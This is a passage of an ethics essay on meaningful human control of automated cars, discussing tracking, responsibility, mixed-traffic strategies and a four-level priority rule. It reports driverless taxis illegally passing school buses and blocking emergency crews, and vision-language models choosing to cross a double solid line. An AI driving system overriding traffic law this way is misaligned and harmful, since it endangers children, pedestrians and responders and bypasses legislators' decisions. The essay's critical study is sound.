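If the taxi takes the nurse's favourite route by coincidence, it does what she wants, but she controls the route no more than someone who hopes for rain controls the weather. To count as control, tracking must therefore involve more than agreement between a car's behaviour and someone's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which excludes lucky guesses. In one of their examples, a television viewer sees Roger Federer serve for the match in the Wimbledon final and switches off, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. He later wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick therefore requires not only that a belief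 be true, but also that the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

Applied to a car, the test has the same form:

- If the reason held, the car would act on it.
- If the reason did not hold, the car would act differently.

Software can give the right answer for a long time for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that slowed down for the stripes of zebra crossings instead of for people would have a similar fault. It would seem to work well at the crossings but would endanger anyone who crossed elsewhere.

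The nurse can apply the test by changing her mind and asking the taxi to go along the river. If it does, it is following her wishes. If it stays on the ring road, its earlier route matched her wishes only by luck. Bystanders who merely approve of the taxi's driving do not control it either, because it would drive the same way if they disapproved.

Veluwenkamp shows that this reply depends on what a reason is. A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act, such as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Writers on meaningful human control often talk about intentions and plans, which suggests that they have motivating reasons in mind, but Veluwenkamp argues that they need normative ones. For example, a drug addict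 has strong motivating reasons for taking the drug but lacks guidance control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. Classical utilitarians, for example, think everyone has the same moral reasons. If a child would be hurt, that is equally a reason for the engineer, the passenger, the councillor and a stranger in another city to want the car to stop. A car that responds perfectly to this reason is not responding to one of these people more than the others, so tracking cannot show who is in control.

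Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Defenders of the theory could deny that everyone shares the same moral reasons, but this would commit them to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They could accept motivating reasons instead, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracking only to judge how the system behaves, and use tracing to determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers this last reply, and it gives a sensible result for the nurse. The taxi follows her plan to go home, but she is not responsible for how it drives.

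### Too many controllers

The taxi responds to the nurse, the pedestrian, the engineers, the company and the legislators, and perhaps to the voters who elected them. If all these people have some control, learning that the taxi was under human control may not help an injured cyclist much. A company might even use the idea to spread nearly all of the blame to others.

Control is best understood as a matter of degree. A voter's wish for safe streets affects an automated taxi only through a long series of other people's decisions, and she probably has no idea how its software works. The company's head of safety may be able to change the software and know exactly what it does badly. Tracing identifies people like the head of safety, so it leaves far fewer candidates than tracking does.

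Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Tempe crash and rejects the idea that the company could satisfy tracing by arbitrarily naming a junior employee as the responsible person. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technically feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

The theory still has a weakness, because the person who satisfies tracing need not be one of those whose reasons the car tracks. A taxi could follow the commercial aims of its managers while the only person who understood the dangers was an engineer they ignored, who had no power over the car. To rule this out, defenders of the theory should insist that the person who answers for the car also has the authority to change or stop it.

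### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons the system should track, only that they be human. For cars, they suggest all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's odd interpretation of them. People who accept the theory could still reject this list. Two of them might watch a taxi squeeze past a cyclist and disagree about whether it was under human control, because one thinks the cyclist's wish for space should have counted for more.

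The theory does not specify whose reasons a vehicle should follow. This is a limit, but it is hard to see how a definition of control could avoid it. If philosophers wrote the right controllers into the definition, they would be deciding a political question without consulting anyone. The theory at least makes the question explicit. If a company claims its taxis are under meaningful human control, the public can ask whose reasons the taxis follow and object to the answer. A regulator could not use the theory as a standard until somebody had answered that question.

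Agreeing on whose reasons count might not be enough either. Kozlovski doubts that a car should respond only to normative reasons. It would be sensible for a car to refuse if its user wanted to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. But suppose a gambling addict wants to go to a casino and bet the money for his child's education. He has strong reasons not to go, yet it is far from obvious that his car should refuse to take him.

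Even good reasons may fail to pick out a single best action. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. On a smaller scale, a taxi might have to choose between a fast route through a quiet residential street and a slower one along a main road. The passenger's time and the residents' sleep have no common unit. Kozlovski argues that neither a restriction to normative reasons nor the proximity scale deals with such cases.

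Kozlovski leaves the solution to future work but describes two philosophical approaches to human choices. One is to pick a more precise standard, even if the choice is arbitrary. The other is Ruth Chang's view that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. A taxi presumably cannot commit itself to anything, but a city council could adopt a policy of keeping taxis off residential streets at night. The taxi would then have a definite reason to track, and the councillors could answer for it. Human drivers choose between such routes every day without losing control of their cars. The problem is therefore less damaging than it looks, provided that someone with authority makes the choice.

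### Control gaps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory partly to prevent responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that no such gaps exist. By their definition, a gap exists only if a machine or an organisation does something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that some harms are just accidents, so there is no blame to assign, and that in other cases someone is indirectly to blame because she could have prevented the harm earlier, as a drunk driver could have.

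Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In the Tempe crash, the supervising driver looked away until it was too late, so in the last second the software determined whether the car would brake. It had causal control but nothing like moral control. The gap was already dangerous before that night, whether or not anyone would later deserve blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. Meaningful human control is one of their four methods for doing this, along with safety engineering, social control, and making artificial agents into moral agents.

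A defender of meaningful human control can accept most of this. Tracking is largely meant to supply the moral responsiveness that a control gap lacks. Indirect blame also resembles tracing, and both rely on the case of the drunk driver. Veluwenkamp had already written in 2022 that people would need meaningful human control even if responsibility gaps did not exist, so that the right person has the control that responsibility requires.

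The disagreement matters more for what engineers do first. If their main concern is a control gap, they may be able to reduce the risk with a lower speed or a separate lane before anyone has worked out who would be to blame for a crash. That order seems sensible, but someone still has to notice when the risk changes, and Uber had no manager whose sole job was to do so. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also deny only that there are gaps in blame, which is one kind of responsibility. A pedestrian who narrowly escapes a driverless taxi may blame nobody and still want someone to explain why it did not stop.

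## Should automated cars adapt to people, or people to automated cars?

Most people drive just well enough to get where they are going, and may creep over the speed limit or roll through a stop sign. Automated cars usually follow the rules more strictly and leave larger gaps. This difference makes it even harder for people and software to predict one another in mixed traffic. For example, a driver who expects the car in front to pull out may be surprised when it keeps waiting. People have to learn one set of expectations for human drivers and another for automated ones.

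The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids described three strategies for making human and automated driving compatible. They wrote mainly about drivers, but Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, extend the strategies to pedestrians and cyclists:

- Automated cars imitate human driving, including some of its rule-breaking.
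- People follow the rules as strictly as automated cars do, if necessary because technology makes them.
- Manufacturers stop short of full automation in cities and keep a human driver for difficult situations.

Each strategy would make some encounters on the street easier, but at the expense of something else that people value.

### Cars that drive like people

People already know how to read human driving, so they can rely on the same habits if an automated car edges forward when it is about to go and hesitates when its software is unsure. Keeping pace with traffic may also help, because a driver stuck behind a car that obeys a speed limit that seems too low may try to overtake dangerously. Pedestrians who could not count on every automated car to stop would probably look more carefully before crossing. A car might even rev or inch forward to discourage someone from loitering in the road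 to hold up traffic.

The main drawback of letting automated cars copy drivers' rule-breaking is a loss of democratic legitimacy. Public authorities set speed limits, and voters have some influence over those decisions. If a company programs thousands of cars to exceed the limit by 5 miles per hour because most drivers do, its engineers have in effect raised the limit without consulting the public. They may also have made the street more dangerous, since authorities set limits partly for safety. Mecacci and colleagues add that software may copy people's rule-breaking without taking into account the circumstances that sometimes justify it.

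This objection applies only to imitating illegal or dangerous behaviour. A car that slows early to show a pedestrian that it will stop is imitating a considerate driver, and legislators would have no reason to object. Nyholm and Smids recommend that human and automated driving each adopt the lawful and morally better parts of the other. That would preserve much of the gain in predictability, but it would not help an impatient driver stuck behind a car that keeps to the speed limit.

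### When breaking a traffic rule is justified

Human drivers may sometimes break a traffic rule for good reason. Mecacci and colleagues set three conditions:

- Necessity: the driver is avoiding a substantial risk and has no reasonable legal way to do so.
- Proportionality: she breaks the rule no more seriously than she must to avoid the risk.
- Accountability: she is able and willing to explain her reasons to public institutions, which can judge whether she acted reasonably and punish her if she did not.

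Suppose a child runs into the road and a driver swerves over a solid line into an empty lane. The swerve was necessary if the driver could not have braked in time, and proportionate if she went no further over the line than she had to. She can also explain it to a court afterwards.

Suppose a company programs its cars to drive at 35 miles per hour in a 30 zone whenever the surrounding traffic does. On most trips there is no danger to avoid and the car could drive at 30, so the policy fails the test of necessity. A slow car may sometimes provoke dangerous overtaking, but these cars would speed even when nobody was trying to overtake. The policy is also disproportionate, because the extra speed depends on how fast other people are driving and not on the size of any risk.

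Accountability is less straightforward. Engineers can explain a rule they wrote, perhaps better than a driver can explain a split-second decision. But their explanation for letting a car speed would be that other drivers speed too, which is a poor excuse from a human driver. It would also explain only a general policy, since nobody considered whether speeding was reasonable on that street at that moment.

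The conditions are strict enough to rule out some harmless behaviour. A driver who crosses a solid line to get round an unloading van is usually trying to save time, so she fails the necessity condition even if the other lane is empty. For automated cars, a better solution would be to change the rule or have the road authority grant permission, as in the traffic-management centre that Calvert and colleagues imagine. The manoeuvre would then be legal, and public officials would be responsible for it.

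### People who behave like cars

The second strategy makes people more predictable. A speed limiter keeps a driver within the limit, and an alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting her car. If everyone drove at similar speeds and stayed sober, automated cars would encounter less unexpected behaviour. Pedestrians are harder to standardise, but police could enforce crossing rules more strictly, or people could wear devices that buzz to warn them of traffic or nudge them towards safer behaviour.

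Some drivers would see this as an attack on their freedom. Nyholm and Smids mention a Canadian lorry driver who went to court over an order to use a speed limiter. Another objection is based on dignity. Some legal theorists think a dignified person applies the law to herself and does not need a machine to make her obey it.

Nyholm and Smids give good replies to objections to speed limiters. Nobody has a legal or moral right to speed, so a limiter takes away only the physical ability to do so. Drivers would still have plenty of other traffic rules to apply for themselves. If automated driving turns out to be much safer, people who continue to drive themselves may have a duty to accept extra precautions.

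These replies are much weaker for pedestrians. They rely on the danger that drivers pose to other people, and pedestrians pose far less. Pedestrians also get none of the benefits of riding in the car and may never have agreed to its presence on their streets. It is therefore fairer to ask drivers to change than pedestrians. Mecacci and colleagues quote a European Commission expert group, which recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those users to adapt to new dangers.

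Wearable devices would also threaten privacy. They would need detailed data about where people went and how they behaved. They would probably not work well unless the law made everyone wear one, and then people could hardly refuse to give up the data. Mecacci and colleagues warn that such technology could lead towards totalitarianism. That is speculative, but the privacy objection does not depend on it.

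### A human driver for difficult situations

The third strategy is to let the software handle routine driving and return operational control to a person when coordination becomes difficult. At a junction where nobody is sure whose turn it is, she can wave another driver through. She can also judge whether a pedestrian in the road is confused or deliberately blocking the car. If something goes wrong, she is there to explain what she did.

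The strategy is fair only if ordinary drivers can do what it requires. Nyholm and Smids apply the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that it is wrong to give people a duty that most of them could not carry out. Some ways of helping the car may be easy enough, but taking over just before a crash may not be. The transition itself can be dangerous, for reasons given in the later discussion of the person in the driving seat.

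It can also lead to scapegoating. Mecacci and colleagues worry that a manufacturer could use a contract to make the driver responsible for constantly watching the system, even if people are bad at that task. The driver would then be the moral crumple zone described earlier. Drivers who must stay ready also cannot sleep or work, and being able to do so is much of the reason for automating the car.

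### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball uses the game of chicken to analyse why pedestrians might deliberately step out in front of cars that always brake. In this game, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians and drivers play a similar game at crossings. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. In his model, which UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of an automated car.

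Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that waiting does a pedestrian 10 units of harm and being hit does her 10,000. Suppose also that if she steps out, a human driver fails to yield 1 time in 100 and an automated car 1 time in 100,000. Her expected harm from crossing is the chance of being hit multiplied by 10,000.

| | Human driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of not yielding | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
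| Expected cost of crossing | 100 | 0.1 |
| Cost of waiting | 10 | 10 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Cross |

With these numbers, she should cross whenever the chance of being hit is below 1 in 1,000. To deter her with more aggressive driving, a company would have to let its cars fail to yield more than 1 time in 1,000, over a hundred times as often as before, which no company could defend. It could program its cars to rev or inch forward as a bluff, but this would stop working once pedestrians learned that the cars always stopped in the end.

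The calculation also assumes that she knows which cars are automated. If she cannot tell, she has to consider the average risk across all cars. With the same invented numbers, just over 90 per cent of cars would have to be automated before stepping out became the better choice. In a city with few automated cars, people could exploit only those they recognised.

Even a car that detects every pedestrian needs room to stop. Millard-Ball includes this condition, but a pedestrian may misjudge the distance. If she steps out too close to the car once in every 500 crossings, and it hits her each time, the expected loss from crossing rises to about 20, and waiting is again the better choice.

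A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows that an automated car cannot always stop in time for a pedestrian. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a student got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit her, and the NTSB recorded minor injuries. She may not have noticed the car, so the crash is weak evidence on whether people exploit automated cars. But someone who relies on such a car to stop could also step out when it is too close to do so.

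Millard-Ball's argument shows what a pedestrian would do if she cared only about these consequences. Real people may also wait out of courtesy or habit, or because they do not trust the car. To test his prediction, researchers would need to compare how often people step out in front of cars they recognise as automated and in front of other cars on the same streets.

It is also unclear whether the result would be bad. Mecacci and colleagues discuss ill-intentioned people who exploit cautious cars, while Millard-Ball sees an opportunity to give pedestrians more of the street. Automated cars might become so slow in city centres that some travellers would walk or cycle instead. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* reports Millard-Ball's warning that others might go back to driving themselves because it would be faster.

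Cities could protect traffic speeds by fencing off the road, removing crossings and punishing jaywalkers. In the example, a fine worth 1,000 units would make waiting slightly better for a pedestrian than jaywalking if the police caught 1 offender in 100. Such fines would deter jaywalking without making the cars more dangerous, but pedestrians would have to adapt to the cars. A city could instead accept slower cars and create more pedestrian streets. The choice depends on whom the street is for, which game theory cannot determine.

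### The school-bus cases

Waymo's automated cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, although Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. This rule should suit an automated car, because it is strict and the bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

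Waymo explained the fault in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused the fault until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus might calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its signals out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

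The fault shows how a reasonable aim can lead to unjustified rule-breaking, although Waymo had not programmed its cars to copy drivers who pass school buses. Getting out of a bus's way is considerate, and human drivers do it too. But it did not justify passing this bus, because children might have been crossing and the car was avoiding a delay, not a substantial risk. The software put getting out of the way ahead of children's safety, which legislators had already decided was more important.

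The Austin school district wrote to Waymo about the violations. It described one case in which a car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road" (letter quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students were being picked up and dropped off. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's count of 19 incidents and asked whether the company would comply with the request. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

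Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 17 November and said it now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's comparison with human drivers deserves some weight. The company pointed out that people in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, while CBS News reported at least two dozen for Waymo by late January 2026. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals do not show which are more likely to pass a stopped school bus illegally. The law also requires each driver to stop, however badly others behave. A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habit.

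An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is relevant to all three strategies. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody on board was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Four other vehicles then passed the bus. The car's software sent a remote assistant a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it.

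A car that imitated the other drivers would not have waited at all, but if they had followed the rule as strictly as the car first did, nobody would have passed the bus. Help from remote staff changed the car's correct decision to a wrong one. These findings are preliminary, and one incident is not enough to establish how often remote staff make such mistakes, but it is a reason not to assume that human judgement will resolve every situation that is difficult for the software.

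*NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (Talk1370) reports that another Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March and that the NTSB added the case to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents.

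### Are the costs really losses of control?

Mecacci and colleagues argue that all three strategies have drawbacks because someone loses moral control, or it moves to someone who should not have it. When cars imitate illegal driving, engineers take over decisions that belong to legislators. When technology forces people to obey, they can no longer act on their own understanding of the rules, and the state or the designers decide for them. When a driver has to take over from the software, she has operational control but may lack the time or understanding to use it responsibly.

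The diagnosis is convincing for democratic legitimacy and scapegoating. A company that programs its cars to speed has made a decision it had no right to make, even if nobody is hurt. A driver blamed for failing at an impossible task never had the control that would make the blame fair. Looking at who has control also suggests remedies. Legislators can decide which exceptions to allow, and manufacturers can stop giving drivers tasks they cannot perform.

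The school-bus cases also partly fit the diagnosis. The legislature had made its decision, but the cars did not reliably follow it. The district could see the danger but had no power to keep the cars away from its buses. However, Waymo could identify the original fault and explain it publicly within 12 weeks of the first known incident. That is better accountability than one might expect from software that breaks the law, but it did not prevent further violations.

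The diagnosis is less helpful for assessing the drawbacks of the second strategy. A compulsory tracking device would invade a pedestrian's privacy even if it never influenced how she walked. One could call this a loss of control over her data, but the theory describes a different kind of control. A speed limiter does take control from the driver, yet Nyholm and Smids can reply that she had no right to speed. Deciding whether her loss matters still requires comparing her freedom with other people's safety.

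Mecacci and colleagues hope to reduce such trade-offs with a fourth strategy, designing for meaningful human control, which they illustrate with a rule for pedestrian crossings. They say that giving control to pedestrians need not take it from anyone else as long as everyone's interests are aligned. In the hard cases, though, interests conflict. If a pedestrian wants to cross now and a passenger wants to keep moving, the car cannot satisfy both. Mecacci and colleagues accept that some drawbacks will remain. As with the question of whose reasons count, the theory can show who is making the trade-off but does not settle how to make it.

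## Whose reasons should the car follow at a pedestrian crossing?

Mecacci and colleagues illustrate their fourth strategy with a rule for choosing whose reasons a car should follow at each moment as it approaches a zebra crossing. They offer the rule only as an example, but it is specific enough to test.

### Four levels and one rule

The model sorts people into four levels. The reasons in the last column are illustrations.

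| Level | Who | A reason they might have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | To get across safely |
| 2 | Vehicle users, meaning drivers and passengers | To arrive on time |
| 3 | Designers at the car's manufacturer | To make the car's behaviour predictable |
| 4 | The road authority, and behind it legislators and society | To keep the street safe for everyone |

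The levels roughly follow the proximity scale, with the most proximal people at the bottom. The car should follow the lowest level it can, because Mecacci and colleagues want to leave people on the street as much freedom as possible. But someone at a low level loses priority if what she wants conflicts with the reasons of people above her. As a procedure, the rule has four steps:

1. Start with the person at level 1.
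2. Check whether what she wants fits the reasons of everyone at the higher levels, leaving out anyone whose own wishes conflict with the levels above them.
3. If it fits, do what she wants.
4. If it does not, move up one level and check again.

Without the exception in step 2, a driver could cancel a pedestrian's priority just by wanting to break the law. The procedure always ends, because nobody ranks above level 4.

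### Three cases from the original model

In the simplest case, a woman steps onto the zebra crossing as a car approaches. Traffic law gives her priority, the designers built the car to obey the law, and the driver is content to wait, so the car stops.

Suppose the driver is late and wants to go anyway. His wish conflicts with the law, so it does not count against the pedestrian's, and the car still stops. If he tries to take over, Mecacci and colleagues would have the car deny him operational control so that it keeps responding to the pedestrian and the legislators. This is reasonable if there is a pedestrian. But if the software has mistaken a shadow for one, the driver can see the error but cannot correct it.

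In the third case, a teenager stands on the crossing to hold up traffic for fun. The law does not give him priority for that purpose, so the procedure moves up to the driver. She can sound the horn, take over and steer carefully round him, or leave the car to its programmed response. She cannot have the car hit him, because the authority's concern for safety still limits the choices at lower levels. A passenger in a driverless taxi has fewer options because she cannot steer. If the taxi is empty, nobody is at level 2, and the car does whatever its designers decided.

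### Three further tests

Mecacci and colleagues do not work through the next three cases, which are added here to test the rule.

A six-year-old chases a ball into the road 50 metres from the crossing. If the law forbids crossing there, her wish to cross conflicts with level 4, and the procedure moves up to the passenger. He presumably wants the car to stop, and the authority's concern for safety requires it to stop in any case. The car rightly brakes, but the procedure has treated the child as it treated the teenager. Sounding the horn and edging round her would be wrong. The car should also brake before its software determines whose reasons have priority. It would be better to make avoiding injury a limit on every option than a conclusion the procedure has to reach.

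The child also complicates tracing. Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the ability, knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. A six-year-old lacks all of these, so a car that followed this literally would ignore what she wants. A more sensible reading is that she does not control the car, and that it protects her because legislators and engineers want it to protect children. Mecacci and colleagues also suggest teaching pedestrians how to deal with automated traffic. That could help adults, but nobody should rely on it for young children.

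In the next test, a police officer stands at a crossing with traffic lights and waves cars through on red. The model doesn't account for her role. She appears to belong at level 1 because she is on foot, and her gesture conflicts with the red light that the road authority installed. The car would therefore ignore her, although drivers normally have to obey an officer over a signal. Designers could fix this by assigning people to levels according to their current role. The officer would then be at level 4 while directing traffic and at level 1 while walking home. But level 4 would now contain two conflicting instructions, so the designers would need another rule giving the officer priority over the light. The car would also have to distinguish her from anyone else in a reflective jacket.

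The last test is a conflict between a cyclist and a pedestrian. A taxi turning into a side street has stopped for a man on the crossing, and its rear is blocking a cycle lane. The cyclist wants the taxi to move forward, while the pedestrian wants it to keep its distance. Both are at level 1 and both wishes are lawful, so the rule cannot choose between them. A designer could add a tie-breaker that favours whoever is in more danger, which here is the pedestrian, since the cyclist would only be delayed by a few seconds. It would be better still if the taxi waited to turn until it could clear both the lane and the crossing.

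### How well the rule works

The case of the teenager depends on recognising bad intentions. A woman who has stopped on the crossing because she feels faint may look just like someone blocking it on purpose. Mecacci and colleagues accept that the system must be able to detect when a person has stopped responding to other people's reasons, but they argue that this does not require human-level artificial intelligence, because clever street design and physical constraints can solve much of the problem.

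This is a good reply where safety is concerned. A raised crossing slows every car, however its software interprets the pedestrians' behaviour. Street design can also reduce the need to judge intentions. At a crossing with a signal, the car only has to detect whether the pedestrian's turn is over, not why she is still there. It might then sound its horn at someone who is ill, which is unpleasant but much less serious than hitting her. The rule can therefore allow some mistakes about intentions, provided none of them lets the car injure anyone.

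A different problem arises when lawful wishes at two levels conflict. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross where the law gives nobody priority, and a passenger wants his taxi to keep going. The passenger's wish is lawful, so it counts in step 2. The pedestrian's wish conflicts with it, so she loses the priority the rule gave her and the taxi drives on. Read literally, a rule meant to favour pedestrians lets a passenger overrule them whenever the law doesn't settle who goes first. The rule works at a zebra crossing mainly because legislators have already settled that. A simple fix would be to let the road authority, but not the passenger, overrule a pedestrian.

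The ranking is a moral choice, as Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge. Pedestrians and drivers are about equally proximal, so the proximity scale gives no reason to put one before the other. Mecacci and colleagues favour pedestrians mainly because pedestrians are more vulnerable. That is a good reason, but not always a decisive one. A city might sensibly give a tram carrying 100 people priority over one person who wants to cross. The model allows this, since the council could make it a rule at level 4.

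Mecacci and colleagues also consider the objection that a pedestrian always has a safety reason to want slower cars, so drivers would never be free to choose their speed. They reply that pedestrians care about things besides safety, and that a well-designed system could permit some speeding where the danger is low. Permitting speeding is hard to reconcile with their complaint that companies have no authority to relax speed limits. A better reply is that the road authority already weighs safety against other aims when it sets the limit, and can raise it on a street it thinks is safe enough for faster traffic.

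### Driverless taxis at emergency scenes

The police officer at the crossing is an example of a common problem. Emergency crews redirect traffic with flashing lights, cones, flares and hand signals, for obvious reasons. How driverless taxis behave around these crews is therefore evidence of whether the cars follow the reasons of public authorities.

In late 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove into an active police standoff, according to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*. In Atlanta, another driverless taxi entered a crime scene where a SWAT team was working. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, and some blocked emergency vehicles. Stopping when unsure is usually cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block an ambulance.

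Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* reports that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in Austin and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved it shortly afterwards. Legal Reader credits Texas regulations, through which the local police had learned how to handle such cars. The training was useful, but it gave the police operational control over a car that had failed to respond to their reasons. Moving the car also took up an officer's time during an emergency.

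In July, NHTSA demanded that the companies solve the problem, Moon reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to them that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases", according to Stumpf in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*. His staff had documented several cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison promised to meet the developers by the end of the year and threatened enforcement if they did not fix the problem. Texas was also beginning to require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

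The incidents continued after the letter. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that on 14 September a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo car in a standoff with a fire engine that was trying to enter the driveway.

None of these accounts shows how often the cars fail. People rarely film a taxi that pulls over properly for an ambulance, and calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many emergencies the cars handled well. But cones and flares are standard ways of telling drivers that an authority's reasons have changed. Cars that repeatedly miss them do not yet track those reasons reliably, even if they stop at every ordinary red light.

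### Passing a cyclist over a solid line

At an emergency scene, the instruction is usually clear, but the car may fail to recognise it. In some everyday situations, people disagree about whether the car should obey a rule that it does recognise.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. The researchers described an automated car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting and the opposite lane is empty, but a double solid line forbids crossing into it.

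Several experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Only one, who was also the only expert on the law of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. Others thought it should pass, arguing that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable and that a slow car can frustrate its passenger and disrupt traffic.

Suryana and colleagues identified 13 kinds of reasons in the interviews, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort, fairness and respect for local customs. The experts consistently put safety first and often thought other aims could outweigh legality. But putting safety first did not settle what the car should do, because some experts thought it safer to avoid a risky manoeuvre and others thought it safer to keep traffic flowing. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would be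 difficult to build into a car. They propose that cars obey the law by default but be allowed to depart from it in limited ways if safety is fully maintained.

The four-level rule would keep the car behind the cyclist. The cyclist may want the car gone and the passenger wants to pass, but both wishes conflict with the ban on crossing the double line. Most of the experts who said what the car should do would therefore reject the rule's answer. But as with the unloading van, passing fails the necessity condition if the main aim is to save time.

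The experts' view is a reason for legislators to reconsider the law on double lines, although the researchers recruited this small group through their own contacts and referrals. One expert pointed out that UK law already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. With a similar exception, the four-level rule would let the car pass a slow cyclist.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried replacing the hierarchy with scores. Their simulated car continuously estimates how well its behaviour suits a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver, on a scale from 0 to 1:

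- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it spends more than 5 seconds that close.
- The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

The policymaker's and driver's scores follow the formula e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the software makes a new plan and can temporarily reduce the penalty for crossing the line. Without this system, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the car passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

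How the car came to break the rule matters more than the speed of the trip. A driver's impatience after less than 12 seconds was enough to make the car cross the double line. By the same formula, the car could be about 1.8 metres over the line before the policymaker's score fell below 0.7. Whoever chooses 0.2 and 0.7 therefore decides how much rule-breaking a policymaker should tolerate. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their system detects when a plan no longer suits someone but does not resolve conflicts between people.

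Another possibility is to let software weigh the reasons in each situation. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4.1 a similar scene with a cyclist. Without stated reasons, none of the models chose to pass in any run. When the researchers added the 13 kinds of reasons to the instructions, the largest model passed in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when they also told it to reason in steps. The smallest model passed in at most 11.

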